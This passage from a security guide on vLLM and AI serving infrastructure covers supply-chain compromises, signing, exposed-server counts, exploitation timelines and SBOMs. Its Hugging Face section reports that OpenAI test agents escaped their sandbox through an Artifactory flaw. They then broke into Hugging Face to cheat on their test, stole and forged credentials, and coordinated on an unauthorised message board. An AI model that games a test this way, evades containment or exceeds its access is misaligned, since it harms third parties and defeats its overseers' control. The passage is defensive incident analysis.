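Several companies sell hardened images, which leave out unnecessary packages and get frequent updates. Chainguard lists only six findings for its standard vLLM image (one high, three medium and two low), none of them in vLLM itself.

The large gap between this result and SUSE's 53 findings doesn't measure the benefit of hardening. Chainguard's image contains a build of Python from the end of October 2026, while SUSE's has a version of vLLM from many months earlier. Most of SUSE's findings would also be absent from an ordinary image with current packages. Both companies publish figures for their own products, and Chainguard gains from a short list. A seller can also leave out findings it judges harmless, sometimes by publishing a VEX statement that says so.

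A seller can harden an image by removing packages that vLLM doesn't need, but to fix a flaw in vLLM itself, it must write its own repair or wait for the project's. A second Chainguard image, *vllm-openai-fips*, has encryption that meets a US government standard. It contains vLLM 0.29.0 and has 16 findings, including seven in vLLM. None of the 16 is high or critical. OSV records one such case of waiting, in which a Chainguard package with vLLM 0.17.1 contained a flaw until the company moved to 0.19.0 in April 2026.

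A hardened image also isn't necessarily small. The standard image still includes the programming language Perl, the source of one of the six findings, and Chainguard's inventory lists Bash, a program for running typed commands that would also be useful to an intruder.

Under Minimus's terms of sale, "hardened" describes the image when it was built and doesn't guarantee that it is free of flaws. Users of the free version get no promise about how fast fixes will arrive, and paying customers may get them first. Before buying a hardened image, an operator should ask how many days usually pass between a vLLM security release and the seller's new image. If that is longer than the operator would need to update the official image, the hardened one could leave the server open to the most dangerous flaws for longer, even if its scan shows far fewer findings.

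## What happens when a package, a build tool or the model hub is compromised?

Most operators would hesitate to load a model that a stranger uploaded last week, but they install updates from projects they already use with little thought. An attacker who compromises one of those projects, or a site that distributes its files, can reach many of its users at once. The attacker can steal the credential the project uses to publish releases, or tamper with a tool it uses to build or check its software. Sometimes an attacker can do without a break-in by publishing a malicious package under a name that operators or their tools will install by mistake.

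### A package name registered in two places

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly versions, which developers use for testing, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch's developers kept it on their own package index and had never registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it there, and pip, which searched both indexes, installed that package instead. It collected environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Anyone who installed a nightly version with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received it. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

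An organisation that keeps private packages on an internal index runs the same risk. It can reserve their names on PyPI, or make pip use only the internal index and copy approved public packages there.

### How a security scanner led to malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many models, so an operator may well put it in front of vLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and access keys.

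The attack began in another project, the vulnerability scanner Trivy. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the first break-in to late February, when an autonomous AI bot used a misconfigured workflow to steal a privileged credential from Trivy's GitHub repository. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that break-in to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, so it picked up the malicious version, which stole the credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the project's developers believe the compromise came from Trivy.

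With that credential, the attackers could skip LiteLLM's build system and upload files straight to PyPI. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so someone who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code looked for SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for Kubernetes and the three largest cloud providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, which looks like a LiteLLM address but belonged to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the file that runs the gateway. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, told a security mailing list that day that version 1.82.8 also had it in a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts. If an operator had installed 1.82.8, starting any program in the same Python environment, including vLLM, would have set off the theft, even if the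 program didn't use LiteLLM.

The first upload came at 10:39 UTC. PyPI blocked the packages about 40 minutes later according to LiteLLM's developers, or about three hours later according to Red Sky Alliance, a security firm. The developers still advise everyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and it seems sensible to go by that longer period.

People quickly noticed the malicious file and reported it on LiteLLM's GitHub page. An automated project that runs new packages and watches what they do also flagged version 1.82.8, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144*. But the entry in Python's vulnerability database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload and, by either estimate, after PyPI had blocked the packages. A vulnerability scanner that uses this database would have helped operators find the malware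 only after that.

LiteLLM's official container image wasn't affected because its build uses a list of exact package versions. People who built their own image that day and installed LiteLLM with pip without specifying a version may have included the malware. PyPI can't remove it from those images, so each new container started from one would run it again. Deleting the package also doesn't recover stolen credentials, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

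LiteLLM's developers then checked earlier releases. They computed each file's hash, searched the file for traces of the attack and compared its contents with the matching commit on GitHub. The last check matters most because it can reveal code that someone added after the developers finished writing. They list 20 packages and 20 images as clean. They stopped publishing until 30 March, when they released version 1.83.0 using a new build system with more separate stages.

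An operator who waited a few days before installing new releases would have avoided both versions, but this rule needs an exception for releases that fix a serious flaw. The waiting period should also apply to scanners, because an operator who scanned a vLLM image with the malicious version of Trivy could have lost credentials as LiteLLM did.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test.

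The agents weren't supposed to have unrestricted internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, the program that supplied the test machines with software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), calls the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

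Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. The site processes uploaded datasets automatically, and two weaknesses made it possible to attack it through a dataset's configuration. The agents used one to read files, including credentials, from the machine that processed the dataset, and the other to run their own code. Both weaknesses resemble the flaws in vLLM's model loading, where a configuration file that looked like plain data could also start a program.

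From there, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. An ordinary configuration mistake made this much easier. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, somebody had assigned a single shared credential to the wrong group, which gave it administrator access to several clusters.

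Hugging Face's monitoring systems had produced several warnings, but nobody connected them soon enough. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its systems, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the logs and recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

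### Did the agents alter any published files?

The agents had the means to alter some Hugging Face repositories. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site. Anyone with such a credential can usually replace the files in that user's repositories, and the new files appear under the user's name. Because the dataset was public, other attackers could also have found the credentials.

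The agents also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. A malicious release of its Transformers library could have spread to vLLM servers much as the LiteLLM releases spread to LiteLLM's users.

OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and changed one. They submitted the change as a draft, which made Hugging Face's build system run a small program that contacted an external system. The draft was never merged into the software or included in a release. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's findings, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches. The two accounts are not quite consistent, unless Hugging Face was describing what remained after the draft and its branch were gone. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* takes the finding to mean only that no unauthorised change reached users.

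For published files, Hugging Face's conclusions are reassuring, though they aren't equally strong for every kind of file:

| Kind of file | What Hugging Face concluded | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Its own packages and container images | Verified clean | They matched the expected digests |
| Users' public models, datasets and hosted apps | No evidence of tampering | Review of the intrusion |
| Five datasets that seem connected with the test | The agents accessed them | Review of the intrusion |

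A matching digest is strong evidence that a file hasn't changed, provided the expected digest comes from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends more on how complete the logs are. Still, a large-scale change to models seems unlikely, because the agents wanted solutions to a test and changing model weights wouldn't have helped them.

Operators can compare file hashes instead of relying on Hugging Face's word. Anyone who recorded a model's hashes before July can download the files again and check that the hashes match. Those who first downloaded a model during the intrusion can compare its hashes with those of an older copy, perhaps one at another organisation.

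Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left code from security exercises throughout the systems, and it looked very similar to rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Staff rebuilt any system where they couldn't tell the two apart.

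In July, noze noted that no outside forensic team had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's account. METR's investigation in August focused on how the agents behaved, so it does little to show whether every public file is intact. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* added details from public evidence, including that agents had uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub. This doesn't mean that they changed an image anyone relies on.

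### A swapped image in OpenAI's own package store

Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they attacked OpenAI's installation of Artifactory, which many other companies also use. Artifactory keeps local copies of packages and container images so that machines inside the company don't have to download them from the internet each time. An operator might keep a local copy of vLLM's image in the same way.

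On 9 July, an agent sent Artifactory a specially made request for an image. Artifactory read the request one way when choosing where to download the image from and another way when choosing what name to store it under, so it downloaded an image that the agents had made and stored it under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the agents' version, though OpenAI found no sign that any did. The flaw is now identified as CVE-2026-66384. vLLM's list of allowed sites had failed for a similar reason, when two libraries read the same address differently.

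A request by digest would have failed instead of returning the agents' image. Operators who copy images into their own store should keep requesting them by digest, since the store can be compromised too.

The agents later took over Artifactory itself. They got it to fetch a malicious Ruby package, and Artifactory rebuilt objects from the package's data before checking that this was safe. LMDeploy had the same flaw in how it handled pickled messages. Even storing packages therefore carries some risk, because the program that stores them also has to read them.

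### What signatures and attestations would have stopped

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed. A provenance attestation records who built a file, from what source and how. It lets an operator require, for example, that a package come from the project's own build system and not from someone's laptop.

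A project normally stores a long-lived PyPI credential in its build system, where a malicious tool can steal it. With trusted publishing, the project instead registers one build workflow with PyPI, which gives that workflow a new, short-lived credential for each release. If LiteLLM had used this method, it would have had no permanent PyPI credential for the compromised Trivy scanner to steal. This works only if the scanner runs separately from the publishing step, because a malicious scanner inside that step could request a temporary credential itself.

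A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the company behind the most widely used software for YOLO models, shows the limits of these measures. Attackers used a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) to get into the project's build system, which then produced two releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Because Ultralytics used trusted publishing, both releases had genuine attestations that correctly listed the official build system as their origin. The attestations helped investigators work out what had happened, but an operator who checked them would have accepted the malware. The attackers then used an old PyPI credential that Ultralytics had left active to publish two more releases, which had no attestations.

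The measures would have had different effects in each case:

| Case | Trusted publishing | Operator requires a valid signature or attestation | Operator pins an earlier file by hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | No effect, since the attacker owned the PyPI name | Stops it, if PyTorch signs the real package | Stops it |
| First two Ultralytics releases | No effect | No effect | Stops them |
| Last two Ultralytics releases | Stops them, if the project also deletes old credentials | Stops them | Stops them |
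| LiteLLM | Probably stops it | Stops it, if LiteLLM's real releases have attestations | Stops it |
| Swapped image at OpenAI | Doesn't apply | Stops it | Stops it |

Pinning works best, and operators can do it without help from the developers. But every pin eventually has to change, and the operator must then decide whether to trust a new file. Signatures and attestations are most useful at that point. They have to be mandatory, because if an installer accepts unsigned files, an attacker can leave the signature out.

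Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and any Python code, and signs the list of hashes. An attacker who steals an upload credential or takes over the hub can replace the files but can't sign a new list without the developer's key. With signed models, users could have checked the files themselves in July, whatever had happened to Hugging Face's servers. A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, however, because a developer can sign a model that contains harmful code or has no refusal training.

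Signing software also creates a new key to protect. At both OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents stole keys used to sign login credentials, then forged credentials that the systems accepted. Those keys weren't used to sign software, but a carelessly stored release key could be stolen just as easily.

LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, always with the same key. It recommends taking the public key from a specific commit on GitHub, because a release tag could later point to a different key. The March attack didn't affect the container images, and the signatures don't protect someone who installs LiteLLM from PyPI.

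The same gap can exist for vLLM, whose package, image and models are distributed separately. Any of them may be unsigned, and a signature on one may not cover another. PyPI displays attestations on the page for each release's files, and cosign, the tool LiteLLM uses, can check an image's signature. For a model, the operator has to look for the developer's signature and confirm that it covers the files on Hugging Face. Nvidia, for example, began signing models in its own catalogue in 2025, but copies hosted elsewhere may lack the signature.

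If there is no signature, an operator can compare the file's hash with one from an independent source, such as the developer's own website.

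## How many servers are exposed, and how quickly are flaws exploited?

A malicious package reaches operators through their own updates, but an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in a running server must first find a server that has it. Servers reachable from the internet are easy to find because companies such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA continually connect to public internet addresses, record the responses and let customers search the results. Researchers use these records to count exposed servers, and attackers can use them to pick targets.

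### How scanners recognise a model server

A scanner identifies a program by its fingerprint, such as its port, its web page title or a phrase in its reply. Ollama, which many people use to run open-weight models on a single computer, normally uses port 11434 and replies "Ollama is running". In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA's records for the fingerprints of 15 AI tools and found 320,102 services as of 20 April 2025. They checked samples by hand and estimated that 2.8% of the matches were wrong.

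A fingerprint match shows only that something at an address replied as the program would. The server may run a version without the flaw, or require a login for anything useful. It may also be a honeypot, a decoy that imitates the fingerprint so that researchers can record attacks. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore counts a language-model server as confirmed only if there is evidence of both the program and a model.

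These distinctions greatly affect the count. On one day in September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 machines. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, where over 70% of the machines offered at least 49 services. At the German hosting company Hetzner, no machine offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys and excluded every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then sent two harmless questions to the models on those machines, and about 1,500 machines answered at least one. So only 7% of the original 21,100 demonstrably let a stranger use a model, though some of the others may have been too slow to reply.

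### Why the counts for Ollama differ so much

Ollama has no login, but by default it accepts connections only from its own machine. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that changing one setting opens it to the internet. In that study, SentinelOne and Censys scanned for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. These hosts were never all online at once. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced three quarters of the observations. The scans may also have counted a home computer several times if its internet address changed.

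Most counts for a single date are much lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted only servers that required no login. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) used Shodan alone, while longform.social (2026) compared Shodan with Censys. The most recent figure comes from a Shodan search cited in *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026).

| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
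|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | Services in FOFA's records | 155,423 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Hosts in one day, before and after removing likely decoys | 21,100 and 10,600 |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Hosts in Shodan's records | About 25,000 |
| May 2026 | longform.social | Servers in Shodan's and Censys' records | 25,000 to 30,000 |
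| September 2026 | Elzer and colleagues | Servers in Shodan's records | Nearly 20,000 |

FOFA's figure is probably much higher than the actual number of machines. Only 21% of its Ollama services used Ollama's default port, 11434, compared with 79.8% of the hosts in Shodan's records, according to longform.social. A single decoy that answers as Ollama on hundreds of ports would add hundreds of services to FOFA's total.

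Comparing counts from different researchers is also a risky way to measure growth. In September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through Shodan, while Censys found 21,100. Seven months later, insecurestack counted 25,000 using what it describes as the same method as Cisco. The number of exposed Ollama servers seems to have changed fairly little over that period, although the Cisco and insecurestack counts alone would suggest a twentyfold rise.

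Exposure of AI tools is growing. Censys (2026) found at least one of 43 such tools at more than 294,000 addresses in mid-2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Even an experienced scanning company can mistake decoys for real systems, though. In the same article, Censys corrected its count of industrial control systems after deciding that some probably weren't real.

### vLLM, SGLang and Ray

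Hou and colleagues put the number of exposed vLLM servers at 6,077 as of April 2025, but the true number could be well above or below that. They searched for web pages with "vLLM" in the title, which would pick up ordinary websites about vLLM and miss servers that send only a bare "Not Found" message instead of a home page. The IPv6 study uses that message to find vLLM servers. Of the title matches, 5,775 were on port 443, the standard port for encrypted websites, and only 189 were on port 8000, vLLM's default. Nine domains with names such as nellasushi.es accounted for 468 matches, some of which may be included in the port counts. These domains also matched several other AI tools, and Hou and colleagues suspect that someone set them up from ready-made templates.

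SGLang wasn't among the 15 tools in that survey, and the other surveys don't give a separate figure for it. Some of the thousands of open ZeroMQ sockets that Oligo found may belong to SGLang. But a lot of non-AI software also uses ZeroMQ, and finding an open socket doesn't show whether the program behind it unpickles what it receives.

Ray is a framework that spreads computing jobs over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a large model on several servers. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that Shodan listed more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025. Hou and colleagues had found 365 in April. The counts differ mostly because Hou and colleagues searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, while Lumelsky and Elbaz looked for Ray's control page. Lumelsky and Elbaz also say that some of their 230,000 are decoys, but they don't estimate how many.

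### Twelve and a half hours: the attack on LMDeploy

Attackers can use a scanner's records to find targets as soon as a new flaw becomes public. This happened in April 2026 with CVE-2026-33626, a flaw in LMDeploy. Like early versions of vLLM, LMDeploy fetched images from any address in a user's message, even an internal one. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reconstructs what followed:

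| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | LMDeploy's developers publish a warning on the project's own page |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub adds the warning to its main, searchable list |
| 22 April, 03:35 | Someone attacks a decoy running a vulnerable version |

Sysdig, a cloud security company, counts from the second event, which gives 12 hours and 31 minutes, because it considers a warning on a project's own page hard to find unless you already watch that project. Counting from the first event gives about three and a half days. Neither number is quite the time to the first attack, because Sysdig set up its decoy only after the warning had reached the main list and would have missed any earlier attacks.

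The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, starting with an attempt to fetch the cloud account's access keys from the metadata service. The attacker later tested whether the server could contact an outside computer and whether databases were running on the same machine. In one request, the attacker tried to cut the link between two LMDeploy machines that share the work of answering a prompt, and so evidently knew, or quickly learned, how LMDeploy works.

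No attack program was public at the time, but the warning named the affected file, the relevant input and the missing check, which was enough to build one. Sysdig argues that language models now make it very quick to turn a warning into an attack. That is plausible, but Sysdig has no evidence that this attacker used a language model.

The Hacker News called the flaw actively exploited. Sysdig recorded a single session, from one address, against a decoy that held nothing of value. This shows that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but Sysdig doesn't identify any real victims.

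### What attackers do when they find an open server

Elzer and colleagues collected much more data of this kind with four decoys that imitated Ollama but ran no model. Two were at a cloud provider and two were on a university network. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

Most of this was reconnaissance. About 79% of the requests were for the server's version or list of models. Many others contained trivial tasks, such as multiplying 7 by 8 or reversing a random string of letters. A fake server with canned answers would fail such a test, so the senders may have been checking for decoys as well as looking for working models. Some of the traffic came from companies that scan the internet, such as Shodan and Censys, so 290,887 isn't a count of attacks.

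Only a few attempts were more serious. Some tried to make the server run a cryptocurrency miner, and others to read password files or cloud access keys. One sender worked through a series of known Ollama flaws and put their CVE numbers in the names of the models it requested. It also included numbers that belonged to unrelated flaws or to none. This pattern suggests an automated tool trying everything on its list.

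More than 9,600 requests named models that run on a hosted service, to which Ollama forwards the request. On a real server connected to such a service, the owner could have had to pay for the answers. A decoy can't show how often such requests succeed on real servers. SentinelOne warns that criminals could use exposed servers to write spam and phishing messages at the owner's expense, but its study counted open servers and didn't measure how many had been misused.

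### Stolen computing time on Ray

The evidence of real damage is much stronger for Ray. Its Jobs API, the interface through which users submit work, accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. Ray's developers regard this as intended behaviour, because they expect operators to run Ray only on a strictly controlled network. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, is therefore marked as disputed, and as of November 2025 no version fixed it. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that many scanning tools didn't report the flaw because it was disputed.

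Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers, mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing passwords and data. In November 2025, Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz described a second campaign that used the same opening and may have begun in September 2024. They don't say how many servers it affected, but they could read the job histories of compromised clusters and see the attackers' programs running. In one case, an attacker had kept a remote command line open for 22 hours.

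The attackers submitted a job that listed every machine in the cluster, then used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on each one. They took about 60% of the processors, so that the owner's work would continue and nobody would investigate. They also hid their GPU use. On one cluster, Ray's control page showed the GPUs as idle while a mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. An operator who suspects this should check GPU use with the driver's own tools, since Ray's figures covered only work that Ray tracked.

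Thieves want GPU time because it is expensive. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, a stolen server with eight of them would cost its owner roughly $580 to $770 a day. Rival groups fought over the same machines with scripts that shut down each other's mining programs.

Removing the attackers' files achieved little. GitLab, which hosts software projects, closed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub removed their files on 17 November, they opened a new project the same day.

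### Flaws without known attacks

Many serious flaws have no recorded attacks. Shortly after the February disclosure of CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM flaw that let a malicious video run commands, Orca Security (2026) found no confirmed exploitation. Orca expected attacks soon because a detailed technical description was public, but no report of one seems to have appeared since.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the attack on vLLM's video decoder. Decoys that imitate Ollama can't record it, and an attacker who quietly copies prompts from a company's server has no reason to announce it. But the attack works only on servers with a video model and takes more skill than submitting a job to Ray, so attackers who want GPUs for mining have easier targets.

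CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities helps show which flaws attackers use. According to Censys, it includes four flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and one in LiteLLM that gives people without an account access to the gateway's database (CVE-2026-42208). An entry is a good reason to patch at once, but it doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, because CISA also counts failed attempts. The catalogue can also be slow or incomplete. For example, the LMDeploy flaw wasn't in it when Sysdig published its account, hours after the first attempt.

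### How fast an operator has to react

If strangers can reach the server, the operator should plan to deal with a serious flaw within hours of the warning. One attack on one decoy can't establish a typical time, and security companies tend to write about the fast cases. But Sysdig says it has seen the same pattern repeatedly in AI software, and an operator can't know in advance which flaw will attract attention. Running a less popular engine is no protection, since LMDeploy was attacked even though it has about a tenth as many followers on GitHub as vLLM.

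Operators can respond within hours by blocking the affected function, then take a day or two to check the new version before installing it. For the LMDeploy flaw, Sysdig suggested having the gateway remove image links or turning off the models that accept images. On Amazon's cloud, operators can also require the newer version of the metadata service, which gives access keys only to programs that first request a token, something LMDeploy's image loader couldn't do.

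Sometimes blocking access is the only option. LMCache's flaw had no fix for nine days, and Ray's had none for at least two years. Operators who keep such software off the internet have more time to patch, and a delay of a few days is usually acceptable if only trusted colleagues can reach the server. To check whether a server is private, operators can search for their own addresses in Shodan or Censys. They should look at every port, because more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found weren't on the usual one.

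Operators can also gain time by subscribing to security warnings on each project's own page. The warning about the LMDeploy flaw appeared on the project's page three days before it reached GitHub's main list.

Updating a server doesn't remove an attacker who already has access. On Ray clusters, attackers added their own login keys and set the machines to download the malware again every 15 minutes. If a vulnerable server was open to the internet for more than a few hours after the warning, the operator should replace every password and key the server could read and look for signs of a break-in. If there are any, rebuilding the server from a clean image is safer than trying to clean it.

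## What does a software bill of materials reveal, and what does it miss?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When a new flaw becomes public, an operator may have only hours to find out which servers contain it. An SBOM can make this search much faster because a program can compare the list with a database of known flaws.

### What an entry contains

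Chainguard's SBOM for its vLLM image lists 617 packages, with the type, name and version of each, and sometimes its licence. These details can be ambiguous. The list has one entry for "aom", version v3.13.1, and another for "aom-libs", version 3.13.1-r0. Both belong to the same AV1 video library, but the second uses the name and numbering of a Linux distribution. A program that only compares names would treat the two as unrelated.

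SBOMs therefore also use standard identifiers. A package URL (PURL) combines the place a package comes from with its name and version. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), an older system that NVD uses, identifies software by its maker and product name. A short entry for vLLM might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "vllm",
  "version": "0.13.0",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.13.0",
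  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }]
}
```

A fuller SBOM adds a hash of each file and records each component's dependencies, so an operator can find out why an unfamiliar package is there.

The example uses CycloneDX, a format from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The other common format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for tracking flaws. Both are official standards with similar basic features, so the choice matters little for finding a vulnerable package. SPDX has also had fields for models and datasets since version 3.0, released in April 2024.

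### Finding the affected images among forty

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to match an SBOM against known flaws. A program looks up each component's PURL or CPE in databases such as NVD and OSV. A component matches if the database lists the same package and the component's version is within the affected range.

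Suppose an operator has forty container images and has stored an SBOM for each. vLLM's developers announce CVE-2026-22778, the flaw that let a malicious video run commands on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) names the affected package as vllm on PyPI, the first affected version as 0.8.3 and the first repaired version as 0.14.1. In words, the operator's query is:

> List every image whose SBOM contains the PyPI package vllm in version 0.8.3 or later, but earlier than 0.14.1.

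The result might look like this:

| Number of images | vLLM version | Does the query return them? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Not installed | No |
| 1 | 0.7.3 | No, the version is older than the flaw |
| 2 | 0.9.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.13.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.15.1 | No, the version contains the repair |

The program has to compare each part of the version as a number. In alphabetical order, "0.9.2" comes after "0.14.1" and "0.13.0" comes before "0.8.3", so a text comparison would put both versions outside the affected range and miss all five vulnerable images. OSV's record also lists all 18 affected releases individually, which avoids the problem.

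The operator now has five images to deal with instead of forty, but needs a separate record of the image digest each server uses to know where they are running. The flaw affects only servers that run a video model, and an image's SBOM usually can't show which model a server runs, because vLLM downloads the model after the container starts.

The answer also depends on how quickly a database lists the flaw. vLLM's developers disclosed it in February 2026, but OSV's record is a copy of an entry in Python's vulnerability database dated 29 June. A tool that used only the Python database would have missed the flaw for almost five months. Other databases listed it much earlier. An operator doesn't have to wait for any of them, because the developers' warning already contains the version numbers that the query needs.

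### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

In 2026, government agencies published two lists of what an SBOM should contain. CISA wrote the general one, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), with 17 partner agencies from the United States and other countries. It was published on 29 July and replaces the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2021 list.

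The new list has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, identifiers and licence. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, with which tool, and whether before, during or after the build. An SBOM made from source code before the build may show the components the developers specified, while one made from the finished image shows those that were installed. Ten of the fields are new, including the hash of each component and a signature by the SBOM's author.

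CISA also expects much broader coverage. Under the 2021 list, an SBOM only had to cover top-level dependencies, meaning the packages a program uses directly. Under the 2026 list, it should cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. An SBOM's author should say whether any missing information is unknown or withheld.

CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. This is a demanding standard because it requires the SBOM to be complete. An operator can still use incomplete SBOMs to find some of the vulnerable images.

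A general SBOM can describe vLLM and its packages in detail but says little about the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the G7 countries, published minimum elements for AI systems in May 2026, which France's cybersecurity agency announced in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). An SBOM that also records models, datasets and their origins is called an SBOM for AI, or sometimes an AIBOM. The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters, which are meant to be added to a general SBOM:

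| Cluster | Elements | What an operator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with which tool |
| System | 9 | Which models and other software work together, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The hash of the model, its licence, and which model it came from |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the training data came from and whether it is sensitive |
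| Infrastructure | 2 | Which frameworks, libraries and hardware the system needs |
| Security | 4 | Which protections the system has, such as access controls and safety filters |
| Performance | 2 | How well the system resists manipulation and how reliably it runs |

The model's hash and its lineage, meaning the models it was derived from, are probably the most useful additions for an operator. The operator can use the hash to check that a server has the file the SBOM describes. If someone discovers a back door in a popular model, the operator can use lineage to look for other models made by training it further.

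The G7 document defines both elements loosely. It allows a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files. A hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a change to the configuration file, where all four of vLLM's model-loading flaws began. The document also treats lineage as part of a general description of the model. If a developer writes the lineage as ordinary text, a program can't reliably search it.

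### Who has to provide an SBOM?

Neither list is binding. The G7 document describes its elements as not mandatory, and CISA's list creates no new requirements. A duty to provide an SBOM has to come from a law or a contract.

The main law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, September 2026) gives December 2027 as the date this becomes mandatory. The duty falls on those who put products on the EU market, so a company that sells a product containing vLLM there would probably have to produce an SBOM, while one that runs vLLM only for its own staff probably would not. Technical documentation doesn't necessarily reach customers, so an operator who wants a supplier's SBOM should ask for it in the contract.

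In its list, CISA advises organisations to request SBOMs and to set out their expectations in policies and contracts. The list doesn't itself oblige US federal agencies to demand SBOMs or their suppliers to provide them, so an operator that sells to a federal agency needs to check the terms of its contract. Some sectors also have their own rules. For example, Rajbahadur and colleagues note that US medical-device regulation refers to SBOM formats.

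### How complete are SBOMs for AI models?

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined what such an SBOM would contain for models on Hugging Face. From about 2.9 million public models, they selected 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran OWASP's generator on each one. The generator reads a model's public information, including its model card (the page where developers describe the model), and writes an SBOM in CycloneDX format.

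The generator also gives each SBOM a score out of 100. It calculates the share of fields present in each of five categories, multiplies that share by the category's weight, adds the results and makes a deduction if too many important fields are missing:

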